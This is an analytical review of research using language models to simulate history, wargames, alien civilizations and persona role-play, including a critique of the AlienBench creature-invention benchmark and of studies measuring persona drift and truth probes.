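Researchers have also used language models to replay historical conflicts. WarAgent, an early system described in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), simulated both world wars. In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which has a detailed record of who did what on each of its thirteen days. They first tried to reproduce the crisis with one agent for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, then ran it again, requiring Kennedy to take a hard line throughout.

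The first simulation ended in peace with tense relations, as the real crisis did. In the second, with the hardline Kennedy, small clashes broke out around 23 October, and the crisis ended in a limited conflict. GPT-5 mini compared the agents' decisions with the historical ones and scored their similarity at 72.5 for the first simulation and 66.3 for the second.

The peaceful ending came partly from a script, written by another language model, that set out a storyline and scheduled events. The probability of war rose briefly around the dates of those events. Whenever the simulation departed from the storyline, a "Director" agent introduced an event to bring it back. In the second simulation, the researchers made the president a hardliner, and the models decided only what he and his opponent would do next. Cuba had no agent in either simulation.

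The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. When Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce the real crisis using agents with only a simple identity label, the score was 42.1. With scripts the Director had not reviewed, it was 51.4. A simulation that ended in fighting therefore scored closer to history than two attempts to reproduce the peaceful outcome. The score seems to depend more on how the researchers prepare the agents and the script than on how the crisis ends.

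*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. The models played against one another and copies of themselves. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw in any game.

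Who won depended heavily on the scenario. Against other models, Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. The figures imply that GPT-5.2 played only four games against other models without a deadline, and the scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. The program also sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only that player, so the models did not choose every attack in the record.

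In the earlier wargame in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), one language model chose the nations' actions and another described the consequences. A war in such a game could reflect how the second model portrayed the world's reactions.

### Comparing models with students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had played the same simulations in class. The simulations covered the Middle East, US-China-Taiwan tensions, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played one country or organization and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round, each from three to six options written by the instructors.

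In the first round, the models picked the same option as the students 25% (Grok 4.1) to 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to 16% to 33%. Picking at random from three to six options would give 17% to 33% agreement, so the models did about as well as chance then.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a situation becomes more complex. However, the students learned and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, while the models chose for both rounds at once and so had no results to respond to. Each model also decided for every country in response to a single prompt, so it could plan both sides of a dispute. A fairer test would use a separate conversation for each country and reveal the results between rounds.

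Avoiding escalation was the most common main argument in the models' explanations, at 34% to 38% for each model. GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's, where it was willing to use nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. The options and pressures in a game seem to affect how warlike a model looks, so neither study supports a general claim about its character.

### A murder in Vienna

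In Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer's *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), the model runs the world and a person makes the decisions. Visitors to an exhibition in Vienna played a time traveller who arrives in the city on 15 June 1936, a week before Johann Nelböck shot the philosopher Moritz Schlick, his former teacher. The player has to find out why. One of five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, describes each scene, plays the other characters and offers four courses of action. The player chooses one by pressing a button.

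The designers fixed the date, the task, the number of options and a limit of ten turns. They added the buttons after early trials in which players could type anything and the model let almost every plan succeed, including one designer's single-handed overthrow of the Austrian government. In the final version, some players could still prevent the murder, but only if the model happened to offer the right options.

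The prompt contained very little history because Jahrmann and colleagues wanted to see what the models would supply from their training. The models usually named the murderer correctly but also wrote about dead people as if they were alive. Ernst Mach, who died in 1916, appeared in one story. Llama 3.1 mentioned the mathematician Hans Hahn, who died in 1934, and reported, two years after President Hindenburg's death, that his health was improving. It also named a "Kurt Schröder" as rector of the university, when the rector was Leopold Arzt.

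In a follow-up, *Analysing Historical Distortion in Large Language Model Roleplay* (Glasauer, Jahrmann and Brandstetter, 2026), the same team checked 37 full names from 79 of the games. They found no trace of six, and seven others came up only in conversation. The remaining 24 appeared in the story, but only eight of them could have been in Vienna at the time. The follow-up misdates the murder to July, which probably makes little difference. The results were similar when a second copy of the model played the visitor.

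The answer to the player's question is harder to check than facts about who was alive. In one game, ChatGPT stressed the influence of right-wing ideology on Nelböck. Grok 3 and Mistral reviewed the record of that game and said his motives were mainly personal. The prompt had told the narrator to include political events, so the emphasis on ideology came partly from the designers. Historians still disagree about Nelböck's motives. He had threatened Schlick for years and had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, but he claimed a political motive at his trial, and one later account argues that Schlick's opponents exploited Nelböck's illness.

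### Alien civilizations with built-in growth

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents CosmoAgent, a simulation of contact between civilizations such as Earth, the Klingons and the Vulcans. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 makes each civilization's decisions. Each civilization has five resources: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. It also has a militarist, pacifist or isolationist moral outlook, which it can change between rounds.

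Each round, the model chooses five growth factors, which multiply the five resources:

$$r_{t+1} = M_t\, r_t, \qquad M_t = \operatorname{diag}(m_1, \ldots, m_5), \qquad 1 < m_i < 2.5, \qquad \sum_i m_i \le 9$$

Here $r_t$ lists the resources in round $t$, and $M_t$ is a matrix with the growth factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so no resource affects another. For example, a civilization with no technology can build up its army as fast as an advanced one.

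Every factor is above 1, so the rules guarantee exponential growth whatever the language model decides. With all five factors at 1.8, each resource grows about 357-fold in ten rounds. Xue and colleagues take the resemblance between the simulation's production curve and the growth of real economies as support for their model, but the exponential part of that curve follows from the rules.

The rules also favour war. An attacker wins if its military capability is at least twice the target's, and it then takes half of the target's other resources. A civilization that mobilises for war can multiply its military capability by 3.5 in one round, while one that starts to cooperate must multiply its own by less than 1.6. If the two start out equal, the one that mobilises can therefore be more than 2.18 times as strong after a single round, which is enough to conquer the other.

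Militarist civilizations attacked weaker ones, which Xue and colleagues see as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against broadcasting our location to aliens. But their prompt's description of militarism includes the line "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated", and they call the attack on weaker civilizations "hard-coded". A second agent, the "secretary", also rejects decisions that don't fit a civilization's outlook. The result shows what happens if aggressive aliens exist, but not how likely they are to exist.

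There is a similar problem with the finding that isolationist civilizations sometimes made friendly contact with others, which Xue and colleagues interpret as a careful balance of risk and reward. Once a civilization had discovered another, the prompt required it to express friendliness, start cooperation, reject cooperation or launch a war, with no option to stay hidden.

The tests of delayed information left more decisions to the models. In one version, civilizations learned about each other instantly, and in the other, news took several rounds to arrive, depending on the distance. With the delay, militarists still attacked less developed civilizations at once but prepared before they fought equal or stronger ones. GPT-4's militarists changed 62% of their public actions between the two versions and its pacifists changed 21%, compared with 37% and 9% for GPT-3.5. Some of these changes may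 be ordinary variation, since a model can decide differently when it plays the same round twice. Comparing two sets of runs without a delay would measure that variation.

### No record of what would have happened

Nobody can check whether a hardline Kennedy would have caused a limited conflict. The simulation is somewhat more credible if it first reproduces the real crisis, but the model may do this from memory. When the researchers then change something, the history it memorized no longer provides the answer and may bias the simulation towards the real events.

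In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) defends simulation by comparing it with climate science, where researchers also model conditions they can't create. Researchers could run a simulation of history many times to see which outcomes are common and which are rare. But climate scientists can test their models against many measurements. Repeating a simulation shows how much a language model's answers vary, which is not the same as how much history could have varied.

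A prompt may also fail to make a model simulate the version of the past a researcher wants. Wilkens had GPT-5 write 1,200 opening chapters as if in a given year between 2005 and 2016, and 200 with no date. The dated chapters differed from the undated ones no more than chapters within each group differed from each other. Real prize-nominated novels changed little over those years, so this was a hard test to pass. Still, Wilkens concludes that an experiment such as simulating literary history without a particular writer would require changes to the model itself, or training on text from the period.

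Models may also guess what an experiment is about. Wilkens cites a 2025 study of social simulations by Zhou and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 worked out the experiment in 53% of cases. Many previously reported social effects disappeared when the researchers applied stricter rules, including one against revealing the hypothesis. A prompt that makes Kennedy a hardliner reveals almost all of the hypothesis being tested.

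Another approach is to use a simulated world, where a program can compute what would have happened otherwise. *Intelligence Value*, from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes a project that tested people's counterfactual forecasts in complex simulations for this reason. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) takes a similar approach with language models, using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. The models read a report on the state of a game and answer questions about its future. The program then plays on and scores their answers.

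*CEO-Bench* (2026) tracks the cash of a simulated startup over 500 days, so the result doesn't depend on a judge with hindsight. *CEO Arena* (2026) has eight models run competing companies, and repeats the same market with a fixed rule in place of one model to measure what that model's decisions added.

These answers are exact only for the simulator. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that real markets have no single correct course of events, while simpler ones are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business difficult. A model that does well in Freeciv may still be wrong about a historical leader such as Kennedy.

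Ghosh proposes two further checks for the simulated firm. One places it in an era with an invented history of technology, where the judge should find no hindsight because the model can't know what comes next. The other places it in an era after the model's training ended, which would separate foresight from memory. Even then, researchers would learn only what happened, not what would have happened if the firm had chosen differently.

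Researchers can at least use the historical record to rule out some simulations. If a simulation makes Kennedy a hardliner in October 1962, everything before that month should still match the record, so researchers can check it. If a simulation gets such facts wrong, as Llama 3.1 did with Hindenburg's health, there is little reason to trust its account of what came next.

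## Inventing alien creatures

In the simulated contact between civilizations, a designer had already decided what the aliens were like, but in another test the model invents them. The researcher asks the model for a creature from another planet and counts how many of the creature's features differ from those of ordinary animals on Earth.

The psychologist Thomas Ward devised the task for people in 1994. Most of the creatures they imagined had matching left and right sides, familiar sense organs such as eyes, and legs. Even professional science-fiction writers mostly kept to these features. Ward called the effect structured imagination. He proposed that people who invent a new member of a familiar category start from members they already know, such as dogs, and reuse their features.

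Telling people to be more original has a limited effect. Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, asked one group to invent creatures as wildly different from Earth animals as possible. These creatures were just as likely as a control group's to be symmetrical and to have standard senses and limbs. They differed most in the number of sense organs and limbs.

### How AlienBench scores a creature

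*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) gives a version of Ward's task to ten language models and measures structural novelty, which means that a feature differs in kind from the usual one. A dog with five legs has no structural novelty, because only the number of legs has changed.

The table lists the ten features and applies the rules to an example description invented for this report: "The mellowhorn lives on a grassy plain. It walks on six legs, three on each side, and has four green eyes on its long head. Blue scales cover its body. It eats leaves, communicates only by smell, and reproduces by growing buds that drop off its tail."

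| Feature | Ordinary | Example of a departure | Mellowhorn (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Matching left and right sides | Radial | Three legs on each side | 0 |
| Senses | Eyes, ears and nose on a head | Sensing spread over the body | Four eyes on its head | 0 |
| Movement | Legs | Rolling, jet propulsion | Six legs | 0 |
| Body plan | Head, torso and limbs | No head | Head, body and legs | 0 |
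| Covering | Skin, fur, scales or feathers | Crystal, gas | Blue scales | 0 |
| Reproduction | Two sexes | Budding, spores | Budding | 1 |
| Source of energy | Organic food | Radiation | Leaves | 0 |
| Communication | Sounds or visual signals | Chemical signals | Smell | 1 |
| Habitat | Land surface or open water | Permanently in the air | Grassy plain | 0 |
| Cognition | Central nervous system | Hive mind | Not mentioned | 0 |

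The mellowhorn scores 2 out of 10. Its six legs count as ordinary because it still walks on legs, but it would score 3 if it rolled instead. Saying that it has no central nervous system would add another point, since any feature the writer doesn't mention counts as ordinary.

"Ordinary" here means typical of familiar animals, so a creature can score high without having any feature unknown on Earth. A jellyfish would score at least 5, because it has radial symmetry, no head, no senses on a head, jet propulsion and a decentralised nervous system.

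Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) label every description. Its score is the average of their totals:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{f=1}^{10} d_{jf}$$

Here $d_{jf}$ is 1 if judge $j$ labels feature $f$ a departure and 0 if not.

The judges agreed closely on the totals, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.913, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For single features, alpha ranged from 0.944 for movement down to 0.422 for senses. The low figure for senses matters because senses contribute the most to the scores, and leaving them out lowers a model's average by 0.87 points. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen also note that overlapping training text could make the judges agree for reasons unrelated to the rules. The study compared the judges only with one another, not with human coders.

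The order of the models depended little on any one judge. Each judge's ranking correlated with the ranking from the other two at between 0.89 and 0.99. Judges showed no sign of favouring models from their own company. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from fifth place to fourth without the Claude judge, and the other three models with a judge from the same company kept their places. Dropping any one of the ten features also changed the order only slightly, but this is a weak test because the two rankings still share nine features.

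### Strangeness on request

Each model wrote 30 descriptions for each of six prompts. The baseline prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." A second prompt was for a creature "as different from any Earth creature as possible". Three others specified a planet with no light, with ten times Earth's gravity, or with oceans of liquid ammonia. The last was for a fully detailed description, including the creature's biology. A model's overall score is its average over all 180 descriptions.

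| Model | Overall | Baseline | As different as possible | No light | High gravity | Ammonia oceans | Full detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.55 | 6.88 | 8.74 | 7.11 | 3.40 | 5.89 | 7.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.42 | 4.56 | 9.31 | 4.68 | 1.24 | 5.94 | 6.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.14 | 4.26 | 9.82 | 3.68 | 2.69 | 5.57 | 4.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.72 | 3.20 | 9.19 | 2.37 | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.92 |
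| GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 | 3.07 | 9.61 | 2.80 | 2.31 | 5.02 | 3.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.28 | 2.16 | 8.82 | 2.51 | 0.34 | 3.67 | 2.16 |
| Average of all ten models | 4.99 | 4.10 | 9.33 | 4.05 | 2.20 | 5.20 | 5.08 |

GPT-6 Luna came last overall. Its creatures averaged only 2.16 departures each under the baseline prompt, but 8.82 when the prompt asked for a creature as unlike Earth's as possible. Ministral 3 14B, the overall winner, scored 8.74, which is too close to Luna's score to separate the two with 30 descriptions each. All ten models scored between 8.68 and 9.87 on this prompt. The overall ranking therefore mostly reflects how strange a creature each model writes when it isn't asked for strangeness, and Luna can write much stranger creatures than its baseline score suggests.

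Such a default might be reasonable, since the baseline prompt asks for a detailed description and doesn't mention originality. In one of the published examples, GPT-6 Astra invented the "lanternback", a six-legged grazing animal about the size of a small horse. It lives in thick fog, so it finds its way by heat and vibration, and it signals to other lanternbacks with lights along its spine. The lanternback scored 2.67, but it is a good answer to the prompt.

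Ministral's published example, which scored 6.00, describes a floating cross between a jellyfish, a winged serpent and a circuit board. The description is much less coherent, placing the creature in caverns with zero-gravity sections and later on a high-gravity planet. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen say that high scores don't mean that descriptions are more coherent or better written.

The request for difference affected the models far more than the people in the 1997 experiment, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Ward and Sifonis scored the creatures differently. The request also comes close to stating AlienBench's scoring rule, so a model can score well by replacing each usual animal feature in turn. Nobody has published AlienBench scores for people given the same request.

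### Longer descriptions

Because a missing feature scores 0, a longer description has more chances to earn points. Ministral wrote 1,916 tokens on average, about twice as many as Grok 4.7. Per 100 tokens, Grok scored 0.60, Ministral 0.36 and Luna 0.30, so most of the gap between first and last place disappears on this measure. But dividing by length is unfair to long descriptions, since no description can score more than 10.

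Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen accept that the score mixes originality with elaboration. They reply that human writers also choose how much effort to put into a text, and that the benchmark evaluates text as models deliver it in practice. This approach is reasonable for finding out what a model will produce, but the score is a poor measure of imagination alone.

Length probably doesn't explain Luna's jump. The prompt that asked for full detail left Luna's score unchanged at 2.16 and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's from 3.99 to 3.54.

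### The word "creature"

Small changes in wording had large effects on scores, even when the new prompt didn't ask for anything strange. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote five rewordings of the baseline prompt and collected ten descriptions per model for each. A model's score differed by a median of 1.21 points between pairs of wordings, enough to move a model from sixth place to second under the baseline prompt. The rankings from two wordings had a median correlation of 0.75, though some of the disagreement is probably noise from the small samples.

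The largest change came from a prompt that asked for "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth". All ten models scored higher with it, and their average rose from 4.10 to 6.48. An organism can be a plant, a fungus or a microbe, so a model that takes the word literally has less reason to describe something with a head and legs. The prompt also replaced "imagine" with "picture", but that seems less likely to matter.

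People also respond to this kind of change. Ward and Sifonis asked a third group for "things" rather than animals that might live on another planet, and these participants more often left out standard senses and limbs, though 75% still included them. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises the related objection that the materials used in studies of structured imagination themselves bring familiar examples to mind. Some answers that seem unimaginative may just reflect a sensible reading of the word "creature".

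Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen average scores over six prompts and advise others to use their exact wording. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the absolute scores still depend on the prompts they chose.

### A hurried human baseline

One hundred people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, also answered the baseline prompt. They averaged 1.93 points, below every model. GPT-6 Luna's lead of 0.23 over them could easily be due to chance, but the ten models' average of 4.10 is more than twice the human score.

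The participants had little reason to write much. They earned £6.03 an hour and typically finished in 11 minutes and 21 seconds, or about £1.14 per creature. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that paid participants tend to work quickly and write less, and don't regard the comparison as final. Only 5% of the human descriptions gave the creature cognition unlike that of life on Earth, but participants in a hurry may not have thought to mention an alien's nervous system.

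Earlier studies of people used fewer, more visible features. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, for example, gave people 12 minutes to draw and describe an alien, then coded only bilateral symmetry, two eyes and four limbs. AlienBench's longer list gives a bigger advantage to anyone who writes an encyclopedia entry.

Some participants may have used a chatbot despite the instructions. The researchers removed two suspicious answers but couldn't rule out others. Since the models scored higher than people, undetected chatbot answers would probably have raised the human average, so they can't explain why it was low.

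The published comparison by feature overstates the gap because it uses human answers to the baseline prompt but averages the models' answers over all six prompts, including the one for maximum difference.

### Science fiction in the training data

The models' training data probably includes descriptions of Ward's task and decades of stories about aliens. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen concede that their labels can't distinguish a creature taken from that data from a newly generated one. Several of the departures in their rules, such as crystalline bodies and hive minds, are stock ideas in science fiction, so a model could score highly by combining old ideas.

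Science fiction could also lower the score, because the professional writers in Ward's study mostly kept to Earth-like features. And if memorized aliens account for Luna's 8.82, they were just as available when it scored 2.16, so the prompt determines whether Luna uses them.

A high score doesn't show that a model's creatures are varied either, because AlienBench scores each description separately. Thirty almost identical descriptions of floating jellyfish would all score well. According to SoylentNews, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found in 2026 that commercial models' answers in other creativity tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even where individual models outperformed individual people.

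*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that the Remote Associates Test, a test of human creativity, mostly tracks general capabilities when given to language models. AlienBench clearly doesn't, since Ministral, with 14 billion parameters, beat GPT-6 Astra by more than two points. Open-weight models also averaged higher than proprietary ones (5.40 to 4.58), but the gap falls to about 0.2 without Ministral and Luna.

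### Ten times Earth's gravity

All the models except Gemini 3.8 Flash, nine of the ten, wrote more ordinary creatures for the high-gravity planet than under the baseline prompt. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.34 departures per description. AlienBench treats ordinary creatures as a failure of imagination, but they might be biologically plausible on a high-gravity planet.

*Effects of exoplanetary gravity on human locomotor ability* (2018) estimates that even a highly trained person could walk only at up to three or four times Earth's gravity. At ten times Earth's gravity, a land animal would need strong support, and a fall would be very dangerous. The heaviest land animals on Earth have column-like limbs and thick bones, as *Shape variation in the limb long bones of modern elephants* describes. An alien with similar limbs and bones would get no points for movement, however many legs it had.

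Biologists have made similar guesses. The zoologist D'Arcy Thompson, quoted by Xenology.info, wrote in 1917 that if gravity doubled, most land animals would resemble short-legged saurians (lizard-like reptiles) or snakes. Centauri Dreams' *Life's Adaptations Among the Stars* (2010) reports that the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch expects life on a planet at least seven times as massive as Earth to tend to crawl rather than fly. A crawling animal with short legs scores 0 for movement, while one that slithers like a snake would presumably score 1.

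The models may also have taken this answer from science fiction instead of working it out. Gizmodo describes the usual high-gravity alien of science fiction as short and stocky. Its example is the Mesklinites, who have 18 pairs of sucker-like feet, from the 1954 novel *Mission of Gravity*. A model could therefore produce a squat animal with many legs either by reasoning about weight or by copying the novel.

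Biology can't justify the whole drop, however. Strong gravity makes flying and standing upright harder, but it doesn't obviously prevent an animal from budding, communicating by smell or doing without a central brain. Luna's creatures almost never had any of these features. Perhaps the prompt led Luna to write mainly about bones and muscles, and the other features scored 0 because it didn't mention them. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen have released all the descriptions and labels, so other researchers could check this.

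The models could also have chosen an animal that lives in water. According to *Gravity as a Boundary Condition for the Evolution of Three-Dimensional Multicellularity*, the mechanical load on organisms is about a thousand times lower in water than on land. Stronger gravity increases an animal's weight and its buoyancy by the same factor, so something like a jellyfish could still float at ten times Earth's gravity. It would be at least as plausible as a squat animal with thick legs and would score 5 or more.

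## Whether the persona lasts, and whether the model believes it

AlienBench and most tests of what a character may know score single replies, but in a game or a language lesson, the model has to keep up a character for a whole conversation. Researchers can test this by comparing how the character behaves early and late in the conversation. It is harder to find out whether playing Darwin changes what the model itself treats as true.

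### How to measure consistency

One method is to ask the same question again later. In *SPASM* (2026), researchers ask each persona about its concerns, emotions and motivation several times during a conversation. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the first answer:

$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_0)$$

Here $e_0$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings of the first answer and the answer at turn $t$. Drift is 0 if they point in the same direction.

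This measure counts every change as a fault, even though a character who has just learned that her brother is dead should describe her emotions differently. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) addresses this with characters from long stories, including *Friends* and Harry Potter, whose relationships change over several seasons or books. The model has to write the character's next line at a given point in the story, so a model that played the character the same way throughout would do badly.

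A contradiction check looks for statements that can't both be true, such as two different birthplaces. In the version from *OSPD* (2026), an LLM judge reads the whole conversation and separately scores stable personality, consistent facts and steady style. The conversation passes only if each score is at least 70.

Personality interviews compare the character with an outside description. In 2023, Shao and colleagues interviewed the characters they had trained. A year later, *InCharacter*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, used open questions based on personality questionnaires and had a judge rate the answers. According to *The Miranda Hypothesis* (Thomas, 2026), GPT-3.5 played 32 characters in that study and matched people's profiles of them on 80.7% of the personality dimensions.

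### Drift over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds of conversation. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers asked test questions at ten points in each conversation, from before the first round to the end. They kept these questions out of the continuing conversation so that they couldn't affect what came later.

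The characters gradually became more like the default assistant. In personality interviews, their traits moved away from the characters' known profiles and towards the traits of the same model without a persona. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the model's responses with a persona from its responses without one. After 102 rounds as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, Gemma 3 27B answered a question about crack cocaine by saying that it was programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant.

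When users asked for help, the characters' scores for knowledge, style and staying in role were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered, whereas in the interviews the drop became significant only in the final rounds. This is probably because every interview question prompts the model to play the character, while a request for a recipe doesn't. The early drop matters more in practice, because hardly any real chats last 100 rounds.

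Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models drifted less, though even the largest drifted significantly. An earlier study of nine models, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), found that larger models drifted more. Choi and colleagues had models talk to each other and measured changes in how they conversed, so a model that adapted to its partner might have counted as drifting. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used fixed questions from the user and measured fidelity to a described character, which is closer to what a game designer would want to know.

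A common explanation is that the persona prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea to a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues. LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself in that study, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). The explanation fits the gradual return to the default assistant, but length can't be the only cause, because the difference between interviews and requests for help remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations of equal length.

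### The default assistant can shift too

If the assistant is itself a persona, as Marks and colleagues argue, it could also drift. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long programming sessions. For example, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but name Python and explain why after part of a session.

The researchers saved the conversation at 12 points and asked questions about identity, experience and preferences on copies that they then threw away. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, the researchers also asked the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. The gap is

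$$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{session}}$$

where each $\bar{J}$ is an average score. A positive gap means that the content of the session made the answers less assistant-like.

On five questions about the model as a programmer, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. "Drift" may be the wrong word, since the models seem to answer more freely after reading almost any real session. They continued to describe themselves as AI assistants, and the changes were mainly in their tone and their willingness to state preferences.

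The size of the effect is uncertain. Across 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but judges from five model families disagreed about whether it was positive or negative. Counts of hedging phrases and similar features, which need no judge, also showed a shift in the main session. In a September 2026 update, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest among the newer models, while GPT-6 had almost none.

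A short reminder restored the assistant's usual answers in nearly all models. But the reminder included the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which almost provided the right answer to a question about favourites.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It found that a model's internal activations moved away from the assistant persona in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness, but stayed close to it during coding and writing. The conversations had at most 15 turns and a simulated user, and the researchers didn't ask the model about its preferences. A model could stay close to the assistant persona while coding and still name a favourite language when asked.

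### Simulated users

In the comparison of 23 models, every model continued a session that Claude had written. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) show that such a history can affect the score. They took five long role-play conversations and rewrote only the character's side, once to improve it and once to make it worse. Four models then continued each version. The better history raised their average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13.

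To avoid this, a test has to let each model build its own conversation, which requires a user. Zhu and colleagues collected 5,133 messages from five volunteers who chatted with role-playing models and rated the replies. They fine-tuned a separate model on each volunteer's messages. These simulated users then talked freely with 16 models, each playing ten characters, and could end a conversation at any point.

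The training made the simulated users much more convincing. A judge saw a real message and a simulated one and had to pick the human's. It picked the simulated message 56% of the time for the trained simulators and 18% of the time for a general model prompted to act as the user. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell real messages from simulated ones.

The table shows results for six of the 16 models. The score for whole conversations covers persona stability as well as relationships, plot and coherence.

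| Model | Single replies (of 5) | Whole conversations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.73 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.50 | 4.02 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.28 | 3.42 |
| MiniMax M2-her | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B | 2.86 | 2.23 |

GPT-5.4 wrote the best single replies, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best conversations. The last two models in the table had special training or testing for role-play, yet did worse than most general models. Small differences in the last column mean little, because those scores depended more on the choice of judge.

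The volunteers' tastes also differed. When a judge used rules based on each volunteer's own ratings, Qwen3-Max ranked first of the 16 models for one volunteer and thirteenth for another. Five volunteers are too few to show how common such differences are. The real volunteers did not rate all 16 models, so nobody knows whether they would agree with the rankings their simulators produced.

### A convincing Lincoln from the wrong year

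A persona can stay consistent for 100 rounds and still misrepresent the person it portrays. Thomas gives the example of an Abraham Lincoln persona set in 1847. When asked when a president may go to war without Congress, it defended decisive action in an emergency and appealed to the preservation of the Union. That sounds like Lincoln as president during the Civil War. In 1847, he was a congressman who opposed President Polk's war with Mexico. In a letter of February 1848, he argued that leaving the decision to Congress protects people from rulers who drag them into wars.

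None of the consistency measures would detect this error if the persona made it every time. The error might even raise the persona's score in a personality interview, because *InCharacter* compares the persona's personality with the one people see in the character, and most people picture Lincoln as president.

Thomas suspects that popular portrayals cause such errors. When asked about slavery, a Hamilton persona said it had consistently opposed it on moral grounds, much like the hero of the musical *Hamilton*. The historical record is disputed and includes transactions involving enslaved people that Hamilton handled for relatives and clients. The model was presumably trained on a great deal of text about the musical as well as Hamilton's own writings, but Thomas hasn't shown that the musical caused the answer. The examples are also single replies chosen for a talk.

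Thomas has designed an experiment to test part of the idea but has not yet reported any results. A model would play Lincoln at four points between 1847 and 1865, with three kinds of prompt: Lincoln's writings from the time, a modern biography, or only the date. A historian who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer would then score the 60 answers, giving the most weight to anachronism. The historian would give no points for sounding like Lincoln, because period language can make a modern argument look authentic. Thomas predicts that the biography will produce a coherent but misleading Lincoln.

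### Claims that Darwin would have believed

Even if a persona gets Lincoln's views right, the model may not share them, and asking the model is unlikely to settle whether it does. In *Probing LLM Introspection and Internal Signals in Historical Role-Play*, Smodiš and Gross plan to have narrators of the Vienna murder game report which motive each option points to, but they warn that such reports aren't ground truth about the model's reasoning.

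Sturgeon and colleagues therefore combined behavioural tests with truth probes, which are linear probes for whether a model represents a statement as true. For each of their 15 historical personas, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write sets of 120 statements. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples of the four main kinds for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
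| **False today** | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two kinds in the top row. Both are false, and the researchers matched their topics. If a persona changes the model's view of the aether but not of the Sun's orbit, the change must be related to what Darwin believed, because a general tendency to rate falsehoods higher would affect both.

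They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements that had nothing to do with the personas. To compare models, they rescaled each probe's raw score $s$:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

An average false statement then scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. If training raises the probe's score for an era belief, such as the existence of the aether, from 0.3 to 0.4, the shift is 0.1.

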